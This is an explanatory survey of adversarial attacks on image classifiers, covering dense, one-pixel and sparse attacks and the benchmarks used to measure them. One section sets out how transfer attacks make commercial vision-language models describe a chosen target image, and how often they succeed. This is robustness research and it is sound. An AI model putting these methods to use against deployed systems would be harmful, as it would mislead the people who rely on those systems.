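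*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks by how close each came to the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. An attack that matches this smallest change on every image scores 100%. Each attack was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For fixed-budget attacks, which are given a maximum size of change, *AttackBench* searched for the smallest budget that worked by doubling it after a failure, halving it after a success, and then narrowing the range.

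For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method scored 63% and a repeated version of it scored 95%. APGD, an improved form of projected gradient descent, reached 97.5%. The lowest-scoring implementations of Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool scored 62% and 47%, although both methods were designed to find small changes and APGD was not. The comparison puts these two at some disadvantage, because the cap on passes stopped Carlini-Wagner far short of its usual running time and four of the five CIFAR-10 models had some defence. DeepFool is also fast. For ℓ2 changes it took 21 seconds, compared with 278 for the top-ranked attack, but it scored 41% compared with 93%. A small perturbation from DeepFool proves that the boundary is at least that close, but the boundary is often much closer.

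### AutoAttack

Researchers published many defences that later failed under better attacks, so Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in turn, all with the same limit on how much they may change the image, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the four attacks as two versions of APGD, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier) and Square Attack (which uses no gradients).

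APGD is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts automatically. At set checkpoints it can halve the step and return to the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph, with scores of 3.0, 2.2 and 0.1, this ratio is 0.8/2.9, or 0.28. Multiplying all three scores by 30 leaves the label and the ratio unchanged, but it brings the confidence so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes. An attack that follows that gradient may then fail even though the model is no more robust than before.

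The choice of loss can matter a lot. In Cinà and colleagues' tests of ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, an implementation of APGD that used the ratio scored 97%, while one that used cross-entropy scored 39%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks defended models tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the ranking at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 20 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 30 ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defended models moved by at least five places.

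They also built their own ensembles from attacks that look for the smallest change, choosing the mix on 17 defended models and testing it on 13 others. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, their largest ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. At the ℓ∞ budgets, it did 0.2 points worse. For dense ℓ∞ noise, AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures are therefore about as low as current gradient attacks can achieve, at least on models of this kind.

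### Without gradients, or without the image

Square Attack, described in *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), needs only the class scores. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by ε in every colour channel. The attacker then picks a square at a random place, gives it a new random combination of +ε and −ε, and submits the result. If the margin has fallen, the attacker keeps the new square; otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. Because the stripes change the whole image, this is a dense attack rather than a cluster attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its success rate was similar to that of projected gradient descent, which suggests that hiding the gradients gives a model little protection.

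A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such patterns in 2016 by going through a collection of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would fool the network, added it to the pattern, and brought the total back within the budget. With a budget of 10/255, one pattern changed the label of most ImageNet photographs, including ones not used to build it. A shared pattern can only work if the gradients of different images share directions, so these results are evidence about the network as well as about individual images.

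### How little is enough for a standard model?

Standard models classify almost no images correctly when attacked at the usual noise limits. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) tested attacks on a standard Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack changed the model's answer on every image while altering each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 95% of images and projected gradient descent on 99%.

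A budget of 8/255 is also far more than is needed to fool such a model. In the same study, simple detectors trained to tell attacked images from clean ones reached F1 scores of 92% to 98% on images from AutoAttack. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and guessing scores about 50%. The detectors scored 48% to 55% on images from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which also fooled the network every time. These two attacks stop near the boundary, which leaves much less to detect than using the whole budget does.

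*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports ImageNet error rates of about 63% to 69% under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Since more than half of the photographs were misclassified at 2/255, the median smallest ℓ∞ change is at most 2/255, if photographs that the network got wrong anyway count as needing no change. The error rate hardly grew as the budget rose sixteenfold because the attack's single direction becomes less accurate as the step grows, so the figures for larger budgets reflect the attack's weakness more than the model's strength. Under repeated steps, a standard ResNet-50 gets fewer than one ImageNet photograph in a thousand right at 4/255, according to results that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 with their *robustness* software library.

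Their results for Euclidean length are just as low. A standard ResNet-50 classified fewer than one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly after changes of length 0.25, and fewer than one in twenty ImageNet photographs after changes of length 0.5. The median length of the smallest change that fools the classifier must therefore be below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5 on ImageNet.

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 1.2/255. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, moves each value by 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. An attacker could still save a change of that length by moving about one value in nine by a single step and leaving the rest alone.

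### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of those results come from convolutional networks. Many current systems use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, often 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and compares them with one another. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients of such models are spiky and change sharply when the picture shifts slightly. They compared the gradients of two overlapping crops of one image, using a similarity measure that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80%. The gradients of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept a consistent pattern when the overlap was large.

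This makes it harder to carry noise from one transformer to another, but averaging helps. If σ² is the variance of the gradient across crops and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean, then the variance of an average over K crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 28%.

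Zhao and colleagues used this averaging against commercial vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and produce a text answer. They could not compute these models' gradients, so they computed the noise on four openly available image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. In 300 steps, they altered a source photograph until its lists of numbers were close to those of an unrelated target photograph. They then had the commercial model describe the altered picture and used another model to check whether the description matched the target.

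The table gives the success rates on 100 pairs of photographs.

| ℓ∞ budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 94% | 100% |

Any single success rate is uncertain by several percentage points or more. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, the attack's success rate at 16/255 was 76% against GPT-6 Luna, rather than 58%, and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 1,000 pairs, the rates at 16/255 were 52% to 61% on the three GPT-6 models, 88% on Gemini and 97% on Grok.

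These commercial models seem to need several times as much noise as a standard classifier, but that doesn't show they are more robust, because the attacker's task is harder. The attacker has to produce one particular wrong description without the model's gradients, whereas the classifier's attacker has the gradients and accepts any wrong label. A fair comparison would need white-box attacks on the commercial models, which only their developers can run.

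Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. At 16/255 the attack succeeded on 99% of pairs against GPT-4o and on 96% to 100% against GPT-5, so the GPT-6 models are a clear improvement. Against Claude, the success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5, although a different model judged the older results. Reasoning about the picture gave little protection. The attack succeeded on 98% of pairs against o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons. In some cases o3 detected something odd in the picture but still described the target.

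The attack also works after ordinary JPEG compression. At quality 75, it still succeeded on 97% of pairs against GPT-4o, 82% against Gemini 2.5 and 68% against Claude 3.7. Another defence passes the picture through a diffusion model, which adds random noise and then reconstructs a clean image. The stronger of two settings cut success to 6–8% against all three models, but it comes close to generating a new picture.

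## How often can changing a single pixel change the answer?

Changing one pixel fools a standard classifier much less often than adding slight noise to every pixel, which works on almost every image at the usual noise limits. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, Su and colleagues changed the answers of three networks on 23% to 35% of the images they attacked. On ImageNet photographs, they tested one older network and changed its answer on 16%. Later papers often quote a figure near 70%, which comes from an altered copy of CIFAR-10.

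### Searching over five numbers

Five numbers describe a one-pixel change to a colour image, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. Su and colleagues search for them with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. The method uses no gradients, so the attacker needs only the network's class probabilities.

The search starts with 400 random candidates. Their positions are spread evenly over the image, and each colour value comes from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. About one value in six falls below 0, and another one in six falls above 255. If the attacker clips these values to 0 and 255, many of the first candidates have extreme colours.

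In each round, every candidate $x_i$ gets a challenger, called its child:

$$\text{child}_i = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

Here r1, r2 and r3 are three different candidates picked at random, and the scale F is 0.5. Suppose the image shows a cat and the search picks these three:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| Second candidate | 20 | 8 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
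| Third candidate | 14 | 16 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| Half of second minus third | 3 | −4 | 100 | 40 | −50 |
| Child | 13 | 8 | 255 (clipped from 300) | 80 | 40 |

The attacker tests the child by painting the pixel in column 13, row 8 orange-red, submitting the picture and reading the probability of "cat". If that probability is 58%, the child replaces candidate i if candidate i had only brought it down to 61%, but is dropped if candidate i had reached 55%. Each round consists of 400 such comparisons, and the search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 submitted pictures. On the original test set, Su and colleagues stopped as soon as another class became more probable than the correct one.

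The step size depends on how far apart the candidates are. Early on they are far apart, so the children land all over the image. Once the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the steps shrink and the search mostly refines the colour. An earlier version of the paper printed a plus sign instead of a minus sign between the second and third candidates. Implementing that formula makes the children drift towards bright colours and one corner of the image.

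### Why two sets of figures circulate

Su and colleagues attacked AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16, three convolutional networks from 2013 and 2014. They used two versions of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Success rate, Kaggle copy | 68.7% | 71.7% | 63.5% |
| Success rate, original test set | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

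The high figures come from a copy of the test set on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It contains 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or altered with a few bad pixels. The researchers attacked 500 random images per network, including any that the network had misclassified, apparently treating the network's own prediction as the true label. For the original test set, they retrained the networks to similar accuracy and attacked only correctly classified images.

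Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original images, which seems the most likely explanation for the gap. The damage to the Kaggle images would then have moved many of them close to the boundary before the attack began. The misclassified images can't explain the whole gap. If AllConv was wrong on 14.4% of the Kaggle images, as its accuracy suggests, and the attack changed its answer on every one of them, the attack must still have succeeded on about 63% of the rest. The method of counting doesn't explain the gap either. On the Kaggle copy, an untargeted attack counted as a success if any of nine targeted attacks worked. Counting the same way on the original images gave 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%, almost the same as a direct untargeted search.

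The original test set is better for comparing this attack with others, because most of them use it and leave out images the network already misclassifies. The success rates on that set and the networks' accuracy together imply a robust accuracy of roughly 57% to 66% against this search.

The Kaggle average has also changed between versions of the paper. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes 70.97% from an early version. The May 2019 version has 68.36%, with 72.85% for Network in Network, and the final version has 67.97%. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), which is about a different kind of attack, gives 67.9% for CIFAR-10 and doesn't mention the altered copy.

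Success also depends on the classes. Cats were mislabeled as dogs far more easily than as automobiles, and ships were often mislabeled as airplanes, but the reverse was rare. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer therefore succeeds much less often, with a success rate of 3% to 6% on the original images.

### What the search costs

On the Kaggle images, the search took an average of 16,000 evaluations for AllConv, 12,400 for Network in Network and 20,000 for VGG16, or 31 to 50 rounds. The single-pixel attack in *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing models, tries both black and white at every pixel, which takes 2,048 evaluations on a CIFAR-10 image. Trying all eight extreme colours at every pixel would take 8,192, fewer than the evolutionary search's average for any of the three networks. Such a check tests every pixel, but it can miss an image that needs an intermediate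 colour.

Su and colleagues also tried random changes on the Kaggle images. These succeeded on 49.7% of the images for AllConv, 41.7% for Network in Network and 15.6% for VGG16. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many random changes each image received, 100 and 80,000. The second is supposedly the same number as for the evolutionary search.

The number of random tries per image affects the estimate of how common fragile pixels are. With 100 tries, random search has an even chance of fooling the network on an image if about one change in 145 works. With 80,000 tries, one in about 115,000 is enough. The figure of 100 seems more plausible, because the evolutionary search made 40,000 evaluations (400 candidates over 100 rounds), and 80,000 random tries should have come closer to its result on VGG16. If so, fragile pixels are fairly common on two of the networks, and the evolutionary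 search does better partly because it tries far more changes.

Anyone who reruns the attack should check its settings. Torchattacks, another software library, runs 10 steps with a population of 10 by default, so it makes about 100 evaluations, compared with up to 40,000 in the original search. A low success rate at the default settings is weak evidence that a model is robust.

### One result on ImageNet

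Su and colleagues ran the same search on ImageNet photographs, resized to 227 by 227 pixels, against one network, AlexNet. The success rate was 16.04%. The final version of the paper gives the sample as 105 images and the May 2019 version gives it as 150. No whole number of successes out of 105 or 150 rounds to 16.04%, but 17 out of 106 does. With a sample of 106, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 24%.

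This figure may understate how many photographs are vulnerable. The researchers kept the limit of about 40,000 evaluations even though the image had 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the search could try fewer than one change per pixel, compared with about 39 on CIFAR-10. The average successful search took 25,600 evaluations and changed each colour channel by 158 levels out of 255, more than on any of the CIFAR-10 networks.

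However, AlexNet was easy to fool. It classified only 57.3% of the photographs correctly, so many of them probably lay near its decision boundary. The attack may also have included images that AlexNet already misclassified, since the description of the experiment does not exclude them. The 16% comes from one weak network and a short search, so it is a poor guide to ImageNet models in general.

### Does it have to be that exact pixel?

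In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2020) ran the same search on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images against LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and ResNet, a much deeper one. For every successful attack, they applied the same colour change to a different pixel of the original image. In one test they picked one of the eight adjacent pixels, and in another they picked a pixel anywhere in the image.

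| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows give percentages of the successful attacks, 2,934 on LeNet and 1,638 on ResNet. About a third of these still worked when the change was moved by one pixel without a new search, but very few worked when it was moved to a random place.

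Vargas and Su concluded that the weak spots are receptive fields rather than individual pixels. A receptive field is the small window of the image that a unit in a convolutional layer takes as input. In a layer with 3 by 3 windows, every pixel away from the edge belongs to nine of them. It shares six with the pixel beside it and four with a diagonal neighbour. As further support, they cited the nearly equal adjacent-pixel rates on two very different networks.

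Shared windows can't be the whole explanation, though. A neighbouring pixel is multiplied by a different weight in each window, so the same change doesn't produce the same result. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to have similar colours, so the same change gives them a similar new colour. Two thirds of the moved attacks failed, so the exact position still matters a lot.

The same study followed the change through ResNet. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, which record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Vargas and Su compared the maps for the original and the altered image, and kept the largest difference at each place:

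$$PM_i = \max_k \big|FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\big|$$

Here i is the layer and k is the filter, and they call the result a propagation map. In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot, spread from layer to layer, and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. Some spreading is unavoidable, because each layer of 3 by 3 windows passes a change to another ring of neighbours. But the difference also stayed strong as it spread, at times close to the largest value in the layer's original output.

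But a difference that spreads strongly doesn't always change the answer. In one failed attack, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it was about as strong as in the successful example, yet the network's confidence in the right answer only fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, it also spread widely, but confidence fell by just one percentage point. Averaged over many images, the differences for successful and failed attacks were almost indistinguishable. Propagation maps show how one pixel can affect the output, but they don't predict which pixel will change the answer. The direction of the change inside the network must matter as well as its size, and the maps discard direction by taking absolute values.

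### Exhaustive checks and faster searches

An evolutionary search can miss a pixel whose change would have altered the answer. An exhaustive search avoids this by testing every possible one-pixel change, which is practical on small greyscale images. An MNIST digit, with 255 alternative values per pixel, allows only about 200,000 such changes.

*AESOP* (2023) applied exhaustive search to the 10,000 MNIST test digits. One of its three networks misclassified 0.22% of the unaltered digits and had a one-pixel error rate of 2.16%. This rate is far below any of the CIFAR-10 results, even though MNIST images are slightly smaller and one pixel is therefore a larger share of each image. When a network is accurate and the task is easy, most images can be too far from the decision boundary for one pixel to change the answer. An attacker can also change only one value in a greyscale pixel.

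Other networks for digits may be more fragile. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treated a pixel's value as an unknown and solved for values that change the label. It found one-pixel attacks on every digit image it examined, but it examined too few images to give a success rate.

Most later work has tried to make the search more efficient. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) uses training images to generate a short attack program whose conditions depend on the image's pixels and the classifier's output. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, this method matched or exceeded the best earlier success rates, often with a tenth of the queries. The programs also worked on other classifiers, whereas earlier one-pixel attacks had to start over for each one. In *Exploring Mechanisms for the Evolution of One-Pixel-Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Hnatek (2021)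 reported more successes with a version of differential evolution that adapts its own settings.

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. They describe a 2024 method called RISOPA that ran up to 57 times faster than differential evolution, with similar success on CIFAR-10. They also warn against ranking the methods by success rate, because the studies used different images, networks and settings. The evidence that attacks have become faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that they now succeed on many more images.

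### Larger images, medical images and newer models

The highest success rate on a specialised task comes from breast cancer pathology. In a study that Morshed and colleagues summarise, one-pixel changes to tissue images of 64 by 64 pixels made a classifier miss dividing cells, which help doctors grade a tumour, 91% of the time. The classifier's confidence that they were present fell from 0.96 to 0.10. It was harder to make it detect dividing cells in normal tissue. The review also lists a medical ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell from 88% to 69% under one-pixel changes, so the attack caused errors on about 22% of the images the model had classified correctly.

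| Images | Size in pixels | Network | One-pixel success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 28 × 28, grey | One convolutional network, exhaustive search | About 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | LeNet | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | 32 × 32 | AllConv, Network in Network, VGG16 | 23–35% |
| Breast tissue | 64 × 64 | Pathology classifier | 91%, in the easier direction |
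| ImageNet | 227 × 227 | AlexNet | 16% |

Among ordinary photographs, the success rate falls as the images get larger, from 23–59% on CIFAR-10 to 16% on ImageNet. But the network, the number of classes and the thoroughness of the search also changed, and the results for digits and tissue images don't fit the trend. A fair test would attack the same pictures at several resolutions, with networks of the same design and a search that grows with the image. One study in the review compared small and full-sized medical images, but the review doesn't give separate success rates for the two sizes.

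Recent work on larger images has concentrated on reducing the number of queries an attack needs. Morshed and colleagues report that a method from March 2026, tested on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG16, cut that number by about half, but they give no success rate for it.

The evidence that better models resist the attack is also weak. Vargas and Su provide the clearest sign of improvement because they attacked LeNet and ResNet with the same search, which succeeded 59% of the time on LeNet and 33% on ResNet. But of the three networks Su and colleagues tested, the most accurate was the easiest to fool on both versions of CIFAR-10.

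There is almost no evidence on how often one-pixel changes fool current models. None of the 32 studies in the review, whose search ran to February 2026, measured whether vision transformers resist them. Morshed and colleagues suggest that they might, because a transformer turns a whole patch into one list of numbers and may dilute a single pixel. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, one pixel supplies only 3 of 768 values. But in later layers every other patch can take in information from the altered one, so the model may still answer wrongly. The review also rates ordinary photographs as less vulnerable partly because transformers spread importance across the image, but it has no one-pixel measurements to support that reason. It found no standardised tests of the image encoders in vision-language models either, so the one-pixel success rate against the systems people now use most is unknown.

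## How are a few scattered pixels chosen, and how many are needed?

An attacker who changes only a few pixels has to choose which pixels to change and which colours to give them. Choosing the colours is easier. If the margin changes linearly with a pixel's colour, the best value for each channel is 0 or 1, so several attacks use only the eight colours made from those values.

Researchers have checked every possible position for one pixel, but checking every combination of several is impossible. Five pixels can be placed in a CIFAR-10 image in about 9 × 10¹² ways, and 50 pixels in an ImageNet photograph in about 3 × 10¹⁷⁰. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest successful set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Every practical attack therefore takes shortcuts, and a poor shortcut can make a model look much more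 robust than it is.

### Why a trimmed dense step gets stuck

The most direct method borrows from dense attacks. The attacker takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the k most changed pixels and restores the rest. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, call this attack PGD₀. After each step, it gives every pixel i the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_c (y_{ic}-x_{ic})^2 - \sum_c (y_{ic}-z_{ic})^2$$

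Here x is the original colour, y is the colour after the step, and z is y clipped to the valid range. If no clipping is needed, the score is the squared distance between x and y. The k pixels with the highest scores stay changed.

Suppose an image has three mid-grey pixels and only one may change. The attack has raised the left pixel from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of 0.4, but changing the right pixel would lower the margin more. The next step moves the right pixel by 0.2. Since 0.2 is less than 0.4, the trimming restores the right pixel, and the following step starts from the same image and fails in the same way. The right pixel can replace the left one only if a single step moves it by more than 0.4. Larger steps make that possible, but the gradient predicts their effect poorly.

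Because the set of permitted images isn't convex, an attack cannot move in small steps from one permitted choice of pixels to another without passing through forbidden images or returning to the original pixels. Zhong and Liu also found that PGD₀ tends to get trapped.

Limiting the total change (ℓ1) instead of the pixel count avoids this problem, but it can produce colour values outside the valid range. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried this in *SparseFool* with a version of DeepFool. It fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing about 19 pixels on average, but many of the new values were out of range, and clipping them cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping is rarely a problem for dense attacks because they change each value so little.

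### Following the gradient from pixel to pixel

The first attack designed to change few pixels was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it, the attacker picks a target class and computes how each pixel value affects the score of every class. A pixel ranks highly if changing it raises the target's score relative to the others. The attack changes the top-ranked pixel, recomputes the ranking, and repeats until the model outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. According to *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), the original attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the input values.

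A stronger version of JSMA ranks pairs of values. An ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion such pairs, so the method is too slow for large images.

SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues developed to keep colours valid, avoids this problem by treating the decision boundary as flat. It first runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary and computes the boundary's direction there. It then changes the most influential colour value by just enough to reach the flat boundary. If that value reaches 0 or 1 first, the attack leaves it there and moves on to the next most influential value.

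For example, suppose a linear classifier is given an image of three grey pixels, each at 0.5, and the margin is 1.2 with a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5). Lowering the first pixel by 0.6 would bring the margin to zero, but that pixel can fall by only 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.2. Raising the second pixel by 0.2 then brings the image to the boundary, and the third pixel stays unchanged.

Real boundaries curve, so SparseFool repeats the procedure until the label changes. It also aims beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10, its target is three times as far from the original image as the point DeepFool found. Aiming farther makes it more likely to succeed but increases the number of changed pixels. SparseFool fooled four standard ImageNet networks on every photograph, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues set a similar number of randomly chosen values to black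 or white levels, they fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of the photographs.

### Trying pixels instead of predicting their effects

Croce and Hein's other attack, CornerSearch, uses no gradients. It begins by testing all eight extreme colours at every pixel. If none of these changes is enough by itself, the attack ranks them by their effect on the scores and combines several of the top N = 100. It draws the change at rank i with probability

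$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

CornerSearch tries thousands of combinations of two pixels, then three, and so on up to 50. Each draw has a 1.99% probability of picking the top-ranked change and a 0.01% probability of picking the hundredth.

Croce and Hein compared several attacks on the same standard network, a version of Network in Network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One was Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack, which starts from a dense perturbation and removes the pixels that contribute least.

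| Attack | Success rate | Median pixels changed | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 100% | 47 | 54.5 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 16.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, few-pixel version | 100% | 11 | 16.6 |
| CornerSearch | 99.6% | 2 | 2.75 |

The network is the same in every row, so the fall from 47 pixels to 2 comes entirely from better searching.

Su and colleagues' evolutionary search can also change several pixels, with five more numbers in each candidate for every extra pixel. Modas and colleagues ran it on 100 images per network, starting with one pixel and adding more until the attack succeeded. The median was about 1.5 pixels (0.15% of the image) on a VGG-19 and about 2 pixels (0.2%) on a ResNet-18, close to CornerSearch's results. On MNIST digits, however, the evolutionary search needed a median of about 74 pixels, while SparseFool needed 13. With 74 pixels, each candidate contains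 hundreds of numbers, which is probably too many for this kind of search to adjust well.

CornerSearch needs many evaluations for large images. Testing every pixel of an ImageNet photograph takes 401,408 evaluations before the attack combines any changes. The attack also ranks pixels by the effect of changing each one alone, although the effects may differ when several are changed together.

### Keeping only the swaps that help

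*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), short for sparse random search, starts by changing k random pixels to random extreme colours. It then repeatedly restores some of these pixels, changes the same number of new ones, and submits the result to the model. It keeps each swap only if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on, so it explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

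When Sparse-RS changed 50 pixels, or 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph, a standard VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of 500 images and a ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. PGD₀ reached only 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it uses gradients and Sparse-RS doesn't. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image the network had classified correctly, using a median of 25 evaluations.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to show why keeping only improvements matters so much. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are helpful, and the attack can change up to 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of them are helpful. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful and the attack accepts every step, each set it tries has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of succeeding.

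Now suppose the attack makes random swaps but keeps only those that lower the margin. If it holds j helpful pixels, a single swap makes progress with probability

$$\frac{(20-j)(50-j)}{20 \times 1004}$$

The chance that a swap finds a helpful pixel is one in 20 for the first such pixel and one in 45 for the tenth. The expected total is about 300 swaps, because the search keeps every helpful pixel it finds.

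### Separating positions from colours

Zhong and Liu found a way to make gradient steps work better. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, stores a colour change p and a score for every pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form a mask m, which is 1 for those pixels and 0 for the rest, and the perturbation is the product of the two:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The gradient updates both parts. In the three-pixel example, the right pixel's score can now rise over several steps while the attack still changes the left pixel. Once the right pixel's score is higher, the attack switches to the right pixel in a single step. PGD₀ erased that progress each time it trimmed. If the attack is failing and the mask hasn't changed for three steps in a row, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

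The attack has two versions. One updates only the colours of the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The other updates the stored colours of all pixels, so a newly selected pixel is more likely to start with a useful colour. Neither version is better on every model.

σ-zero, by contrast, looks for the smallest perturbation rather than working within a fixed budget. Cinà and colleagues replace the count, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation:

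$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.1 as 0.91, but a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. The attack minimises this sum together with a penalty that disappears when the model's answer is wrong. The approximation alone would leave tiny changes all over the image, so after each step the attack erases every change below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the model's answer is wrong, which forces the attack to use fewer changes, and falls while the answer is right.

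On a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero changed a median of five colour values, which lie in at most five pixels. That median counts images the network already misclassified as needing no change. The best competing attack needed seven values and took about 230 seconds per image, compared with just over one second for σ-zero.

Because different attacks fail on different images, Zhong and Liu combined three of them in a standard test called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 steps each, and counts an image as robust only if all three fail. Zhong and Liu left out the adaptive step sizes and special loss of the dense AutoAttack because these brought no improvement here.

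### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search, an attack that uses the gradient to pick candidate swaps and the model's actual output to decide whether to accept them. It starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels in random colours. Each step then has four parts.

**Choosing pixels to add.** For every unchanged pixel, the attack computes the predicted gain $\Phi_i$, the amount by which repainting the pixel should lower the margin. It converts these gains to standard scores z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and draws new pixels with probabilities proportional to

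$$e^{z(\Phi_i)/4}$$

A pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. Without the division by 4, it would be 55 times as likely, and the search would keep returning to a few pixels whose predicted gains are often wrong.

**Choosing pixels to remove.** For each changed pixel j, the attack estimates the current contribution $\kappa_j = -g_j \cdot v_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient at that pixel and $v_j$ its colour change. It removes pixels with probabilities proportional to

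$$e^{-z(\kappa_j)}$$

The attack follows the ranking more closely when removing pixels than when adding them, because the ranking is more reliable for removals. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.43 for removing a pixel and −0.17 for adding one.

In each new pixel, the attack sets each colour channel to 1 if its gradient is negative and to 0 otherwise. It doesn't change the colour again unless it removes the pixel and later adds it back.

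The attack submits the new image and keeps the swap only if the true margin has fallen. Otherwise it returns to the previous image and doesn't propose the same pixels again until it has accepted another swap. If too few untried pixels remain, it allows the rejected ones again.

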